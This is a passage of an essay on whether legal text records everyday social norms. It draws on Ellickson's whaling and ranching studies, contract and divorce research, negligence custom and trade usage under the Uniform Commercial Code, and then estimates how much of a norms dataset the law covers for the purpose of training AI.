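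Ellickson first considers rules that would have been wasteful. If a whale belonged to whoever held the carcass, crews would wait for others to do the hard work and then pull the prize away with a stronger line. If it belonged to the first ship to lower a boat, crews would launch too early. He finds that whalers used neither rule. They used three others, depending on where they hunted:

- Off Greenland, a whale belonged to a crew for as long as a line attached it to their boat. This was simple to judge, and it suited the right whale, which is slow and seldom broke the line.
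- American crews hunting sperm whales tended to give the animal to whoever first planted a harpoon in it, provided that they kept up the chase. Sperm whales fight, dive deep and swim in schools, so a rule that required an unbroken line would have discouraged crews from striking first.
- In a few places the first harpooner and the final taker shared the value. Around the Galápagos they split it equally. On Cape Cod, the finder of a dead whale on the beach received a small reward from the crew that had killed it.

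When such disputes did reach court, British and American judges usually adopted the whalers' rule. Ellickson concludes that people can create property rights without the state, and that judges then copied those rights into law.

The historical record may be weaker than this suggests, because much of it comes from courts. In *The Judicial Invention of Property Norms*, Deal (2011) argues that the court in *Swift v. Gifford*, an 1872 Massachusetts case, misunderstood what whalers did. Scholars then took its opinion as proof that the North Pacific fleet had a single rule. According to Deal, crews in the Sea of Okhotsk, off eastern Siberia, had no universal norms and used common sense to settle each dispute as it came up. The two sides in *Swift* had formally agreed that the harpoon rule was uniform among New England whalers, but Ellickson thought this highly doubtful.

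If Deal is right, the whalers still kept order without courts, partly because they were close-knit. But their example gives less support to the idea that such groups settle on efficient rules, since those waters had no settled rule. The case also illustrates a risk of learning norms from judgments, because a court can describe a custom in good faith, with both parties' consent, and still get it wrong.

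### Businesses that left the contract in the drawer

Business is a harder test for the view than ranching, because firms have lawyers and can afford to use them. Two decades before Ellickson's fieldwork, the legal scholar Stewart Macaulay interviewed 68 businessmen and lawyers in Wisconsin about how manufacturers dealt with each other. His *Non-Contractual Relations in Business* (1963) reported that businessmen often did not fully plan their exchanges and seldom used legal sanctions to adjust them or settle disputes.

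Macaulay argued that contract law was often unnecessary and could do harm. Firms that hoped to keep trading with each other already had reasons to keep their word, and insisting on legal rights could damage a useful relationship. They planned carefully and invoked the law when they thought the gains outweighed the harm. Ellickson cites the study as another example of a norm against suing and also draws on its method.

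Macaulay called his results preliminary, and he used words such as "often" and "seldom" rather than rates. An economist later criticised the study for lacking a proper sample and statistics. In a reply that appears in Indisputably's *Stone Soup Mini-Course*, Macaulay says that this critic misunderstood his argument and that many researchers have found something similar in very different places. In *Elegant Models, Empirical Pictures, and the Complexities of Contract* (1977), he recalls a Polish sociologist telling him that managers of state enterprises in communist Poland behaved much like the American businessmen he had studied. Such parallels make it unlikely that Wisconsin was an exception, though they don't measure how common the practice is.

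The 1977 article also criticises legal scholars for generalising about contracts from an unrepresentative set of disputes. A model that learned about noisy neighbours only from court judgments would make a similar mistake.

### Beyond one rural county

Shasta County's population grew by 49% during the 1970s, and in 1981 the county had the highest divorce rate in California. The norms around Oak Run survived a large influx of city people, which suggests that they didn't depend on everyone having known each other since childhood.

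These norms depended on people expecting to meet again. Ellis, a rancher, had lived in the county for less than ten years and cared little what anyone thought of him. His neighbours complained to the Cattlemen's Association, hoping he would at least care about his reputation among other ranchers, but he didn't. The association's president explained that social pressure wouldn't work on a man who hadn't been there "all that long". Ranchers who let their herds roam the mountains all summer were also less considerate than others, perhaps because they had few other dealings with the people whose gardens the cattle reached.

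Strangers were more willing than neighbours to sue each other. *Beastly Neighbors*, Yngvesson's 1993 review of Ellickson's book, recounts that Bob Moquet, a mountain rancher, repeatedly took motorists to small claims court for killing his cattle on the road. Ellickson regarded this as less of a breach than suing a neighbour, since the defendants were outsiders, mostly truckers. Whalers may have followed the same pattern. American courts reported almost no disputes over whales at sea until the 1850s, when the industry began to decline. Ellickson suggests that some captains expected to leave the trade soon and so had stopped worrying about their reputations.

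His hypothesis therefore predicts that norms will be weaker where people seldom meet twice, as on a motorway or in a large city's streets. But an office or a block of flats in a city can still be close-knit in his sense. The book's examples also go beyond rural communities and include professors who photocopy each other's articles in breach of copyright. The study supports the claim that norms govern most dealings within close-knit groups, but it can't show what share of a modern society's dealings take place within them.

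### Neighbours on unequal terms

Yngvesson, an anthropologist, doubts that Shasta County was close-knit by Ellickson's own definition, because she thinks power there was not broadly spread. Ranchers had long-standing ties to the officials who handled cattle disputes, while ranchette owners were mostly newcomers with few allies. Ranchette owners also lost more from a custom of tolerating strays, since they owned few animals that could stray in return. She argues that residents who dismissed Heinz as an odd duck were defending the cattlemen's position at the top of a local hierarchy. Ellickson took the label as a sign that Heinz had broken the norms, but she thinks he was contesting them.

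She offers another explanation for the lack of lawsuits. Courts often treat quarrels between neighbours as a nuisance, and a claim for a few hundred dollars may not cover the cost of bringing it. Victims may have put up with their losses because they had no better option. Heinz's case partly supports her. He won something, but only after a richer opponent had escalated the dispute so far that he had to hire a lawyer.

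Some of Ellickson's evidence points the other way. About half of the landowners he quotes on the virtue of not suing had land in closed range, where victims had the strongest legal rights and so the most to gain from a claim. The two sides also did not divide neatly into cattlemen and newcomers. A small-scale sheep farmer and a ranchette owner organised the main petition against closing the range at Oak Run, and they collected 146 signatures to Heinz's 42. Many people with little land evidently accepted the cattlemen's customs, though Yngvesson could answer that people at the bottom of a hierarchy often do.

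The problem extends beyond one county. *What's So Private about Private Ordering* observes that economists who study self-governing groups tend to treat each group as uniform and so overlook differences in members' incentives. Those differences matter for a hypothesis about joint welfare because a norm can raise a group's total welfare while making some members worse off.

People outside the group may fare worse still. Ellickson acknowledges this in the case of the whalers, who hunted one fishery after another until each was nearly empty. Taking as many whales as possible, as fast as possible, may well have benefited New England at the expense of everyone else. He writes that norms which enrich one group may impoverish outsiders "to a greater extent". Posner (1996), in *Law, economics, and inefficient norms*, describes a common version of the hypothesis that predicts efficient norms only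 among well-informed people with similar resources, whose cooperation does no harm to others. Few groups meet all of those conditions, so knowing a group's norms doesn't settle whether an outsider, or an AI system, should follow them.

### Could the evidence have counted against him?

Another complaint is that the efficiency hypothesis can explain any norm after the fact. Nobody has measured $T$ or $D$ for a whaling rule. A supporter can defend a vague rule by saying that its good incentives were worth the arguments it caused, and a crude rule by saying that avoiding arguments was worth some bad incentives. Ellickson rules out a norm based on a "reasonable prospect" of capture because it would have been too ambiguous. Yet the harpoon rule also required a judgement about whether the chase was still fresh, and the custom on Cape Cod called for a "reasonable" reward.

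Ellickson concedes that successful predictions would be better evidence than explanations of known facts, and that explanations like his risk being "too pat". He responds that his hypothesis still rules out a good deal. Someone who knew only the economics of whaling could not have predicted the exact rule in each fishery, but could have confidently predicted that possession would not decide ownership.

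He also raises two objections to his own hypothesis. The first is that whalers varied their rules by fishery, although his reasoning suggests that they should have varied them by species. He replies that separate rules for dozens of species would have been too complicated, and that crews had to have their harpoons ready before they knew what they would meet. The second objection is that efficient norms should have prevented overhunting. He replies that setting quotas needed science and monitoring that informal groups lacked, and that killing whales quickly may have been in New England's interest anyway. Each reply is plausible, but together they make the hypothesis compatible with both conservation and overhunting, so this part of the history is no evidence for it.

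Two otherwise admiring reviewers noticed that the book doesn't explain how efficient norms come to prevail. Caplan considers this its only weakness. In Reason's *The Irrelevance of Law*, the economist David Friedman proposes that a useful norm can start among a few people who apply it only to each other. They prosper, others join or copy them, and the norm spreads. He argues that competition between whole societies would take centuries, which is too slow to explain whaling norms that seem to have adjusted quickly to new prey.

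This account can be tested because it predicts that norms will emerge where even two people gain by adopting them, but not where the benefit depends on everyone taking part. Two captains gain from agreeing who owns a harpooned whale, but they gain nothing from sparing whales that a third captain will kill. Friedman's mechanism therefore explains both the ownership rules and the overhunting without assuming that the overhunting was efficient.

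Ellickson's observations in Shasta County don't depend on the ranchers' norms being efficient. Even quite inefficient norms could govern what happened when a cow got into a neighbor's alfalfa.

### The law behind the fence

A more basic objection is that Ellickson defined law too narrowly to see how much of it there was in Shasta County. Brigham (1993), in *Order without Lawyers*, argues that Ellickson treats law as the technical rules of trespass that lawyers know, and overlooks ownership. A rancher can complain about a neighbour's cow only because both take for granted whose land it is on. Deeds, leases and the county itself are legal creations, and people use them constantly without calling a lawyer.

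Ellickson partly agrees. According to Yngvesson, his book states that a close-knit group always relies on foundational rules from outside, "legal or otherwise", that secure members' basic rights. His claim is about what people build on top of those rights, so his title exaggerates somewhat. Some readers object to the title because they consider the norms themselves law. DBx (2022), a post on the economics blog Cafe Hayek, calls the ranchers' norms a kind of law that evolved without a legislator, much as Ehrlich would have.

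Someone reading only legal text would learn who owned the land in Shasta County, but almost nothing about what the owners did when cattle crossed the boundary. Still, the norms were not wholly separate from the law, because residents who ignored trespass law day to day fought hard over whether to change it. They believed that closing the range would make cattle owners far more liable for road collisions, which Ellickson considers exaggerated. This belief gave officials a threat that worked when gossip had failed. In 1981 John Caton, the local supervisor, warned Ellis that he would support closing the range at Oak Run unless Ellis fenced three miles of road. Ellis delayed for months, but his men had finished the fence by the time the board met in February 1982, and the board left the range open. Ellis moved away a few months later and had the fence torn down as he left.

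## The view that law and social norms shape each other

Ellis built his fence because a county official threatened to change the law, and the official made the threat because gossip had failed. It is hard to say whether law or a social norm was responsible for the fence. Many sociologists and anthropologists of law consider such mixtures ordinary. They would say that Nay and Ellickson both mistakenly treat law and norms as separate sets of rules, and disagree mainly about which set is the better guide to how people live. People make private arrangements with the law in mind, and judges and legislators take many of their rules from those arrangements. If so, legal text should contain more everyday norms than the ranchers' example suggests, though perhaps in forms that are easy to misread.

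### Settling with the court in mind

By the late 1970s, American states had mostly abandoned the divorce law that Pound described. Only three still required proof of wrongdoing, so few couples had to pretend to quarrel in court. Mnookin and Kornhauser (1979), in *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law*, asked what the law still did for couples who agreed on the terms of their divorce. Judges had to approve those terms, but approved almost anything. An uncontested hearing in Connecticut took four minutes on average. In England, courts changed where the child lived in only 0.6% of uncontested cases. Probably fewer than one American divorce in ten involved a dispute that a court had to decide.

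These figures seem to suggest that the law hardly mattered, but Mnookin and Kornhauser argue that it mattered a great deal. Each spouse compares an offer with what a court would order if the talks failed, so the law gives each of them "bargaining chips". Suppose a court would award the wife a share $s$ of property worth $V$, and a trial would cost each spouse $c$. She will refuse anything below $sV-c$, and her husband will refuse to give her more than $sV+c$. If they care only about money, they will settle on some amount $x$ in between:

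$$sV-c\le x\le sV+c$$

In Mnookin and Kornhauser's example, a childless couple owns shares worth $10,000. A court would split them equally, and a trial would cost each spouse $1,000, so the wife will settle for between $4,000 and $6,000. If the legislature raised her share to 70%, the range would become $6,000 to $8,000, and she would gain about $2,000 without going to trial.

Changing the liability rule in Shasta County had no such effect. Unlike the ranchers, divorcing spouses usually have lawyers to tell them what a court would do, and they can't divorce without a court order. The law influences private bargains most where people know roughly what the rules are and believe the other side might use them.

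Even then the influence is hard to predict. Courts decided custody by "the best interests of the child", a standard that made the result uncertain and hurt whichever parent was more afraid of losing. A father who didn't want custody could threaten to fight for it so that a frightened mother would accept less money. Parents also bargained by norms that the law rejected. In most states, a father had to keep paying child support even if the mother stopped him from seeing the child, and she had to allow visits even if he stopped paying. Many people nonetheless thought that if one parent broke their side of the agreement, the other no longer had to keep theirs. Mnookin and Kornhauser point out that withholding visits or money was often faster and cheaper than going to court.

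Their model was theoretical. Jacob (1992), in *The Elusive Shadow of the Law*, looked for the effect in interviews with 96 recently divorced men and women in Cook County, Illinois. He asked how important their understanding of the law had been in working out the final terms. Two-thirds said they had not used it. The proportion was the same whether they had first thought about the divorce in terms of legal rights or relationships. Many described their lawyer as little more than a clerk.

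Yet most of them had let the law decide how much child support to pay. Illinois guidelines set a minimum, as a percentage of the paying parent's net income. Most of Jacob's respondents remembered the percentage as fixed, and 72% of them did not negotiate the amount for that reason. Only 39% felt they had any real say over the amount, compared with 80% for custody. People who took the figure for granted evidently didn't think of themselves as using the law, so a survey that simply asked people whether they had used the law would understate its influence.

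However, they followed a simplified version of the statute that they had picked up from lawyers, relatives and friends. One woman's cousin thought the percentage applied to gross income. A model trained on the statute would correctly learn that parents could agree on more than the minimum, but not that hardly any of these parents knew this. Jacob avoids generalising from his respondents, who were too few and no longer a random sample by the time he had found them. He also cites researchers who reversed the metaphor and called divorce "adjudication in the shadow of bargaining", because judges mostly ordered what couples had already agreed.

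### Rules made inside a legal frame

Many groups deal with the same laws for decades. In *Law and Social Change* (1973), the anthropologist Sally Falk Moore calls such a group a "semi-autonomous social field", which can make its own rules and get people to follow them but is still open to rules and pressure from outside. A village can be a field, and so can a trade whose members compete with each other.

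One of her examples is the manufacture of expensive dresses in New York. Firms called jobbers designed and sold the dresses, and contractors sewed them. A union contract fixed the workers' wages and hours, but fashions changed so fast that nobody could keep to it and make a profit. When a design was selling, everyone worked longer than the contract allowed. When trade was slow, the contractor might pay his most valued employee while she cruised around the world. The union's business agent was supposed to enforce the contract, but he ignored all this. The contractor gave him whiskey at Christmas, visited him in hospital and made dresses for his wife that would have sold for $300 each.

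Moore argues that the contract was essential to the arrangement, even though people didn't work the hours it set. The agent's tolerance was valuable only because he had the legal power to withdraw it. Similarly, a contractor who let a jobber pay months late was doing him a favour only because the law entitled the contractor to prompt payment. A model trained only on the trade's contracts would be wrong about the working week, but without the contracts it would have no information about what the contractor was getting in return for his gifts. Moore relied on conversations and some reading rather than fieldwork in the trade, so the example is better as an illustration of her idea than as evidence for it.

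Moore did fieldwork among the Chagga, who farm the slopes of Mount Kilimanjaro in Tanzania. In 1963 the newly independent government abolished private ownership of land. When Moore visited in 1968 and 1969, the Chagga were still inheriting and selling plots much as before. In theory, nobody could sell unused land any more, so an owner would put up a small building and sell that. Land had become scarce, and most young men could get it only from a father or uncle, who had no legal duty to provide any, so they had good reason to obey their relatives. A man who fell out with his family and neighbours might go to court with a good case and find that his witnesses didn't turn up.

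The new law, directed against the owners of large estates, did have one large effect that its drafters probably never considered. It ended old loans of land between neighbours. Some families farmed land that another lineage had lent to their ancestors, and acknowledged the loan with a yearly payment of beer or produce. The lenders could traditionally take the land back at any time by paying for the improvements. After 1963 the borrowers felt bold enough to demand that the lenders pay at once or give up their claim, and the lenders could seldom find the cash. Nobody could have predicted this from the statute without knowing about the loans.

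Moore concludes that legislatures and courts can turn custom into law, and that a social field "can make law its custom". Some anthropologists would go further and call a field's own rules law. *Legal Pluralism* gives the usual definition of this idea as the existence of two or more legal systems in the same social field. Whether such rules are called law or custom makes little difference to a model's training, because the dress trade's customs were unwritten either way.

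### Legal ideas in ordinary life

Patricia Ewick and Susan Silbey studied the role of law in the lives of people who had little to do with courts. Over three years they interviewed about 430 people, chosen at random from four New Jersey counties, about their daily lives and problems. In *Common Knowledge and Ideological Critique* (1999), they call their subject "legal consciousness", meaning how people think about the law and act in relation to it. They found that people kept telling the same few stories about the law.

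In the story called "before the law", law is impartial and far removed from everyday life. Rita Michaels, an office manager, told this kind of story about her divorce. Her neighbours and her Catholic family thought she was doing something terrible, but the judge had read the papers carefully and told her she had no reason to go on living as she had. She found the hearing "rather pleasant". Her respect for the law also made her reluctant to use it. When asked whether she would call the police about a quarrel with neighbours, she answered, "I don't use my police that way."

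Ray Johnson told a "with the law" story, in which law is a game that skilled players win. His landlord had friends in City Hall and was used to getting tenants out within a week. Johnson pointed to the clause in his lease that gave him the right to renew it, and stayed. "I'm not concerned about justice," he told the interviewers. The article draws on *The Common Place of Law* (1998), which adds a third story, "against the law", about people who feel trapped by legal power and look for small ways around it.

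Ellickson's ranchers thought that good neighbours don't sue, and some people in New Jersey thought so too. Sophia Silva disapproved of a friend who had sued a neighbour for knocking her child off a bicycle. Silva's own parents had sought no compensation when a neighbour's car ran over her leg, although it left her with a limp. But she later sued a grocery shop after slipping on a piece of fruit, explaining that an elderly customer might have been next. She seems to have followed a norm that suing is acceptable if it protects other people. Court records would show her friend's lawsuit and her own as ordinary injury claims, with no sign that Silva thought the first was shameful and her own served the public.

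People also rely on legal ideas when no one is thinking of suing. In a podcast interview with the University of Virginia School of Law, Silbey discussed people in Boston, New York and Chicago who dig their car out of the snow and leave an object in the space to reserve it. She argues that nobody could understand this custom without "concepts of property, of labor, of trespass, of right". The drivers have not read John Locke, the philosopher who based property on labour, but in her view the law has made his idea part of their culture.

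This is plausible, though the influence could run the other way. Locke thought he was describing a natural right that existed before governments did, and people may have felt entitled to the results of their work long before any court agreed. Ewick and Silbey also define "legality" broadly enough to include things far from any legal institution, so they would probably have found it in almost any interview. Their evidence does show that people borrow legal ideas freely and often change them in the process. For example, ordinary property law doesn't give drivers title to a stretch of public street because they spent time digging it out.

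### What a law tells people about each other

Law can also change norms through the message it conveys, apart from any penalty. Stryker (2012), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, identifies interest in law's meaning as the distinctive contribution of law-and-society research. Diners can infer from a restaurant smoking ban, for example, that many other people mind smoke. They may then feel able to ask a smoker to stop, and the smoker may expect other diners to support the request.

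The psychologists Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck tested the idea on the US Supreme Court's June 2015 decision establishing a right to same-sex marriage. In *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage on Social Norms and Personal Attitudes* (2017), they surveyed 1,063 people in five waves before and after the ruling. After the ruling, respondents saw Americans as more supportive of same-sex marriage than before, but their own attitudes did not change. In a separate experiment before the ruling, Tankard and Paluck told some participants that a favourable decision was likely. This increased both the public support those participants perceived and their own support.

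The survey had no comparison group, because the whole country heard about the ruling at once, and weeks of news coverage may explain part of the result. But the result makes sense, since a social norm depends heavily on what people expect others to approve of, and a famous judgment is evidence of that. The result also complicates Nay's claim that law is a record of values. A law could make a norm look more widely shared without changing private opinion, and its text would then be a better match for what people expect of each other than for what they believe.

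Few laws get that much attention, and a law that people haven't heard of can't change what they believe their neighbours think. Even Chagga court staff barely acknowledged that the land law had changed.

### What is wrong with measuring a gap

By the 1970s, Pound's comparison of law in books with law in action had become a standard kind of research. In a "gap study", a researcher compared a law's stated aim with what happened in practice, reported the shortfall and often recommended a reform. *From the Editor*, a preface in the *Law & Society Review*, describes the gap as potentially "a powerful tool of sociological debunking", because it undermines the law's claim to describe reality. A recurring finding, Silbey (2005) recalls in *After Legal Consciousness*, was that the "haves" regularly came out ahead in a system that promised equality.

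David Nelken criticised this approach in a 1981 essay on the "gap problem", later included in his collection *Beyond Law in Context* (2009). To measure a gap, researchers must first decide what the law was supposed to achieve, and they often assumed that it had a clear purpose which they could identify. The size of the gap depends on which purpose they pick. If the Chagga land law was meant to stop estate owners from exploiting tenants, it hardly applied on Kilimanjaro, where there were few estates to break up, but if it was meant to end private dealing in land, it failed almost completely.

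In 1985, Austin Sarat complained of the "unfortunate persistence" of research that measured how well laws worked. In his view, scholars doing this research were adopting officials' goals as their own standard. They also started from the law and then looked for its effects, so they tended to miss how it had already shaped people's thinking. In *Critical Traditions in Law and Society Research*, Silbey and Sarat proposed studying parts of social life that the field had not previously considered. Ewick and Silbey's interviews are an example of the research that followed.

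Jon Gould and Scott Barclay were kinder to gap studies in their 2012 review of the debate. They accepted that many of these studies had been naive about the law's aims, but credited them with explaining how legal institutions work and how law comes to have effects. They also noticed that scholars had never really stopped comparing what people expect of the law with what they get from it.

This criticism only partly applies to coverage and accuracy, the measures that matter for teaching norms to AI, because someone can compare a rule's wording with what people do or approve of without deciding what the legislature was trying to achieve. The criticism that law and norms are entangled does apply to both measures. The hours clause in the dressmakers' contract would score close to zero on a simple test of accuracy, yet the business agent's whole position depended on it. A mismatch also doesn't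 show whether the rule or the norm should change. The publisher's description of Nelken's collection makes a similar point, that sociological findings about law need further argument before anyone uses them to reshape the law.

### Reasonable care and the place of custom

The law deliberately incorporates social norms, which is a better argument for teaching AI norms from legal text than any of these mechanisms provides. In negligence law, people are liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and judges and juries assess whether someone took reasonable care by asking what a reasonable person would have done.

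Lawyers disagree about whether the reasonable person is average or ideal. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) distinguishes a descriptive reading, on which care is reasonable if it matches what people normally do, from a prescriptive one, on which it has to match what they ought to do. Others combine the two, such as the legal scholar Kevin Tobia, who calls reasonableness "partly statistical and partly prescriptive". The descriptive reading would be best for a model learning norms from legal text, because every judgment about reasonableness would then describe how people behave.

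American courts long ago rejected the idea that usual practice settles what people ought to do. In *Texas & Pacific Railway v. Behymer* (1903), a conductor had ordered an inexperienced brakeman onto the icy roofs of some freight cars. The train jerked, and he fell between the cars. The railway argued that it had handled the train in the usual way. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote for the Supreme Court that usual practice may be evidence of what people ought to do, but that the test is "a standard of reasonable prudence".

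*The T.J. Hooper* (1932) went further. In 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges when a gale sank two of the barges. Other captains had heard the forecast by radio and taken shelter, but neither tug had a working receiver. Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owners responsible even though most companies did not supply their tugs with radios. He wrote that common practice is usually prudent, but "strictly it is never" the measure of prudence, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device.

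The two cases show that custom enters negligence law as evidence, which a court may overrule. This limits what a model can learn about behaviour from the result, since a judgment that tugs need radios doesn't reveal how many had them. The reasoning is more informative, because judges have to discuss what was normal. But they can get it wrong. The trial judge in *The T.J. Hooper* had decided that carrying a radio was almost universal on coastal tugs, as many captains brought their own. Hand read the same evidence and decided that there was no such custom. His opinion is the one that law students read. (Medicine was long an exception to the general rule, since American courts usually judged doctors by what other doctors did.)

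Much of the law's importing of norms also leaves no trace in the text. Experiments suggest that laypeople give common practice more weight than textbooks do, but juries reason in private, as they did in Pound's day. When judges decide alone, they rely mostly on intuition. Arbel's example is a lawsuit over a television advertisement in which Pepsi seemed to offer a fighter jet in exchange for bottle-top points. The judge ruled that "no reasonable, objective person" would have taken the offer seriously. She may well have been right, but she had no evidence of what the teenagers in Pepsi's audience thought, and her opinion states her estimate of the norm as confidently as a finding of fact.

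### Trade usage and the Uniform Commercial Code

Commercial law imports norms more openly. The Uniform Commercial Code is a model statute that nearly every American state has adopted for sales of goods. Under the Code, courts must read a contract in light of "usage of trade", defined as a practice so regular in a place, occupation or trade that the parties can expect to follow it in their own deal. A party has to prove the usage as a fact. The usage can then explain the written terms or add to them, but clear written terms prevail if the two can't reasonably be reconciled. Karl Llewellyn, the chief drafter, wanted the law to follow how merchants actually did business.

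*Nanakuli Paving v. Shell Oil* (1981) is a well-known example. Shell sold asphalt to a paving company in Hawaii under a contract that set the price at Shell's posted price on the day of delivery. In January 1974 Shell raised the price from $44 to $76 a ton. The paving company had already bid for jobs based on the old price. The company argued that suppliers to the local paving trade always held their prices for such jobs, and that Shell itself had done so twice before. A jury awarded the company $220,800, and a federal appeals court upheld the award. The court's long opinion describes many practices in the paving trade on the island of Oahu that were not written in the contract.

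The legal scholar Lisa Bernstein spent years studying trades that had set up their own tribunals, and came to doubt that courts did this often and well. If they did, commercial judgments would be an excellent record of business norms.

Some norms never reach the courts. In *Opting Out of the Legal System* (1992), Bernstein described the Diamond Dealers Club in New York, whose members sealed deals worth large sums with a handshake and a traditional blessing. They took their disputes to the club's arbitrators, who relied on trade custom and common sense and gave no written reasons. The club kept the result secret as long as the loser paid. If he didn't, it told the other diamond exchanges around the world, which could end his career.

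In *Merchant Law in a Merchant Court* (1996), Bernstein found that arbitrators for the grain trade's national association applied the contract and the association's written trade rules strictly, and refused to let custom override either. The arbitrators were merchants themselves and knew every custom of the business, so Llewellyn would have expected them to use that knowledge to soften the written terms. The same merchants were flexible in their daily dealings, where a buyer might accept a load that was a little late or slightly below grade, and perhaps agree on a small discount over the telephone.

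Bernstein explained this by distinguishing two kinds of norm. Merchants who hope to keep trading follow relationship-preserving norms, such as overlooking a late delivery. When trust breaks down and they expect no further business, they want a tribunal to apply endgame norms, which usually means enforcing exactly what the contract says. The buyer who overlooked ten late deliveries was being generous to a supplier he wanted to keep, and never agreed that the supplier had a right to be late.

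A court that follows the Uniform Commercial Code looks for regular practice, which comes mostly from relationships that are going well. The court may therefore find that late delivery is normal in the trade and enforce it as part of the contract. It would be right about what merchants do but would mistake a favour for a right. This mistake could also change the practice, because buyers who know that a court may use their patience against them have a reason to be less patient. Similarly, if a court had ruled that custom permitted the longer hours in Moore's dress trade, the union agent could no longer have allowed them as a favour in exchange for whiskey.

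Bernstein reported a similar division in *Private Commercial Law in the Cotton Industry* (2001). Cotton merchants cooperated generously day to day, but their tribunals enforced written rules strictly. She also questioned whether courts could identify customs reliably. *The Questionable Empirical Basis of Article 2's Incorporation Strategy* (1999) examined how associations of hay, grain, textile and silk merchants had tried to write down their customs around 1900. The merchants often disagreed about what the customs were, even on basic matters. In *Custom in the Courts* (2015), she found that litigants usually proved a trade usage with testimony from themselves or their employees, and rarely offered systematic evidence of what the rest of the trade did.

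### The reply to Bernstein

Jody Kraus and Steven Walt defended the Code in *In Defense of the Incorporation Strategy* (2000). They accept that courts sometimes misread custom, but point out that if courts ignored it, businesses would have to write down everything they now take for granted, and judges could still misread the result. Bernstein's studies don't show which problem is worse. Grain and cotton merchants could manage with strict tribunals partly because their associations had already written detailed rules, which a small firm that buys paving materials doesn't have.

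The Code also partly addresses the distinction between favours and rights. Under its official commentary, courts that can't tell whether a lenient act reflects the meaning of the agreement or merely waives a right should generally prefer waiver. A court that followed this advice would recognise the grain buyer's patience as a favour. But the advice isn't easy to apply. Shell argued that its two earlier concessions were waivers, and the jury was entitled to disagree.

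The reply is a fairly good argument about contract law, and the better rule probably varies by trade. It is less helpful to someone who wants to learn norms from judgments, because even a court that classifies every favour correctly hears about them from people who are now in a dispute over money.

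## How much of everyday conduct legal text covers

The pricing customs of Oahu's paving trade reached a published opinion because a company stood to lose a lot of money. Most everyday norms concern smaller things, such as who washes up or how soon to answer a message. To measure how many of them legal text addresses, researchers need a list of everyday norms. The closest thing to one is *Social Chemistry 101*, the collection that includes the rule about the blender. Its 292,000 rules of thumb apply to about 104,000 situations, and workers labelled the actions in them as illegal, tolerated or legal. These labels record workers' judgments about whether an action is legal, so counting them would not show how many norms legal text addresses. That number also depends on what counts as a norm and what counts as addressing it.

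### Five rules about smoking

Slides from a talk on the collection by Forbes and colleagues show five of its rules about smoking: it is caring to warn a coworker about the dangers, it is okay to ask someone not to smoke in your car, you shouldn't smoke inside, it is bad to expose others to second-hand smoke, and there is nothing wrong with "a little recreational smoke", depending on where you live.

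On a strict test, American legal text covers a rule only if some law contains the same rule, stated just as broadly. Only the last of the five rules passes, assuming it is about cannabis, because state cannabis laws vary. A looser test asks whether the law regulates the conduct in at least some places. Three rules pass this test, because many states ban smoking in restaurants and workplaces, though they mostly leave private homes alone, and this adds the rules about smoking indoors and second-hand smoke. The loosest test counts any law that affects the situation. All five rules pass, since car owners can refuse to let a smoker in and free speech law protects the worried coworker.

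Brigham in effect used the loosest test when he objected that Ellickson's ranchers relied on property law whenever they complained about a cow. That test is too generous for teaching norms. A model can learn from property law that a driver may turn a smoker away, but not that a polite request is fine and a lecture is irritating.

Grouping norms into broad categories also makes legal coverage look high. The science magazine Nautilus describes a study of r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly. The researchers sorted the posts into 29 types of dilemma under six themes: honesty, relational obligation, social norms, fairness and proportionality, harm and offence, and feelings. The law covers some conduct under nearly every theme. Under honesty, for instance, it punishes fraud and perjury but not most lies between friends.

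Lawyers' own categories can be just as broad. Hazy Research's *learned_hands_torts* is a set of 438 posts for testing whether language models can spot legal issues involving torts, the civil wrongs for which people can sue. Its description of the category includes "neighbors treating each other badly", which would probably cover a complaint about a neighbor's blender. But a lawyer who agreed that the complaint raised a tort issue might still advise the client not to pursue it.

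Even with a fixed test, someone has to decide how much each norm counts. If norm $i$ has weight $w_i$, and $c_i$ is 1 when legal text addresses it and 0 when it doesn't, coverage is

$$C=\frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Take an invented list of 100 norms, of which the law addresses ten, including the bans on theft and assault. If every norm counts equally, coverage is 10%. If each of the other 90 comes up ten times as often, weighting by frequency reduces coverage to about 1%. If breaking one of the ten does 50 times as much harm, weighting by harm raises it to 85%. Researchers who mainly want to stop AI agents from committing fraud have good reason to weight by harm, while a company building an assistant to draft people's messages should care more about frequency. (Frequency is itself hard to define. People obey the norm against theft every time they walk past an unlocked bicycle.)

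Coverage also varies by place. In the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, a statute forbids activities likely to disturb people's sleep between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., which could include running the blender. Kolt and colleagues write that developers who align a system with law must decide, among other things, which jurisdiction and which areas of law to use. A developer who chose criminal law and left out tort and property law would lose much of the material on neighbours.

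### What the legality labels measure

The slides illustrate the three labels with ways of treating one's neighbours. Stealing from them is illegal, making trouble in the neighbourhood is tolerated, and telling the authorities when you are in danger is legal. Forbes and colleagues told their workers that "legal" means only "not illegal", and gave coughing without covering your mouth as one example.

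The "legal" label therefore covers both acts that the law regulates in detail, such as driving, and acts that it never mentions, such as humming. In the released data, at least 21 workers separately labelled making dinner instead of eating out, and all chose "legal". Another worker chose "legal" for not buying a friend a wedding present, but also marked it as bad and as something people feel pressure to avoid. The paper gives no totals for the three labels. Totals would show roughly what share of the actions the workers believed the law forbids. That share could be far below the share the law addresses.

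The workers' beliefs are also uncertain evidence of what the law says. They weren't lawyers, and they were judging short phrases that usually didn't mention a state or city. Even people who set out to collect illegal acts make mistakes. *A Study on Question-Answer Dataset for LLM Safety Evaluation* (2026) looked for the specific law behind each test question about illegal activities. The researchers judged 37 of the examples not illegal and could not decide about another ten.

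The coughing example shows how much a label can depend on circumstances. Forbes and colleagues collected their data between November 2019 and May 2020. An uncovered cough was generally legal during that period, but in March 2020, New Jersey prosecutors charged a man with making terroristic threats because he had allegedly coughed on a supermarket worker and said he had the coronavirus.

The list of norms has its own biases. The situations came from the advice column Dear Abby, two Reddit forums, r/AmITheAsshole and r/confessions, and a collection of very short stories about daily life. People write to an advice column when they are unsure who is right, so norms that nobody disputes, including many that the law also enforces, probably appear too rarely. r/AmITheAsshole accepts only non-violent conflicts, so it leaves out much of what criminal law covers. The confessions may partly make up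 for this, since people confess to both crimes and bad manners.

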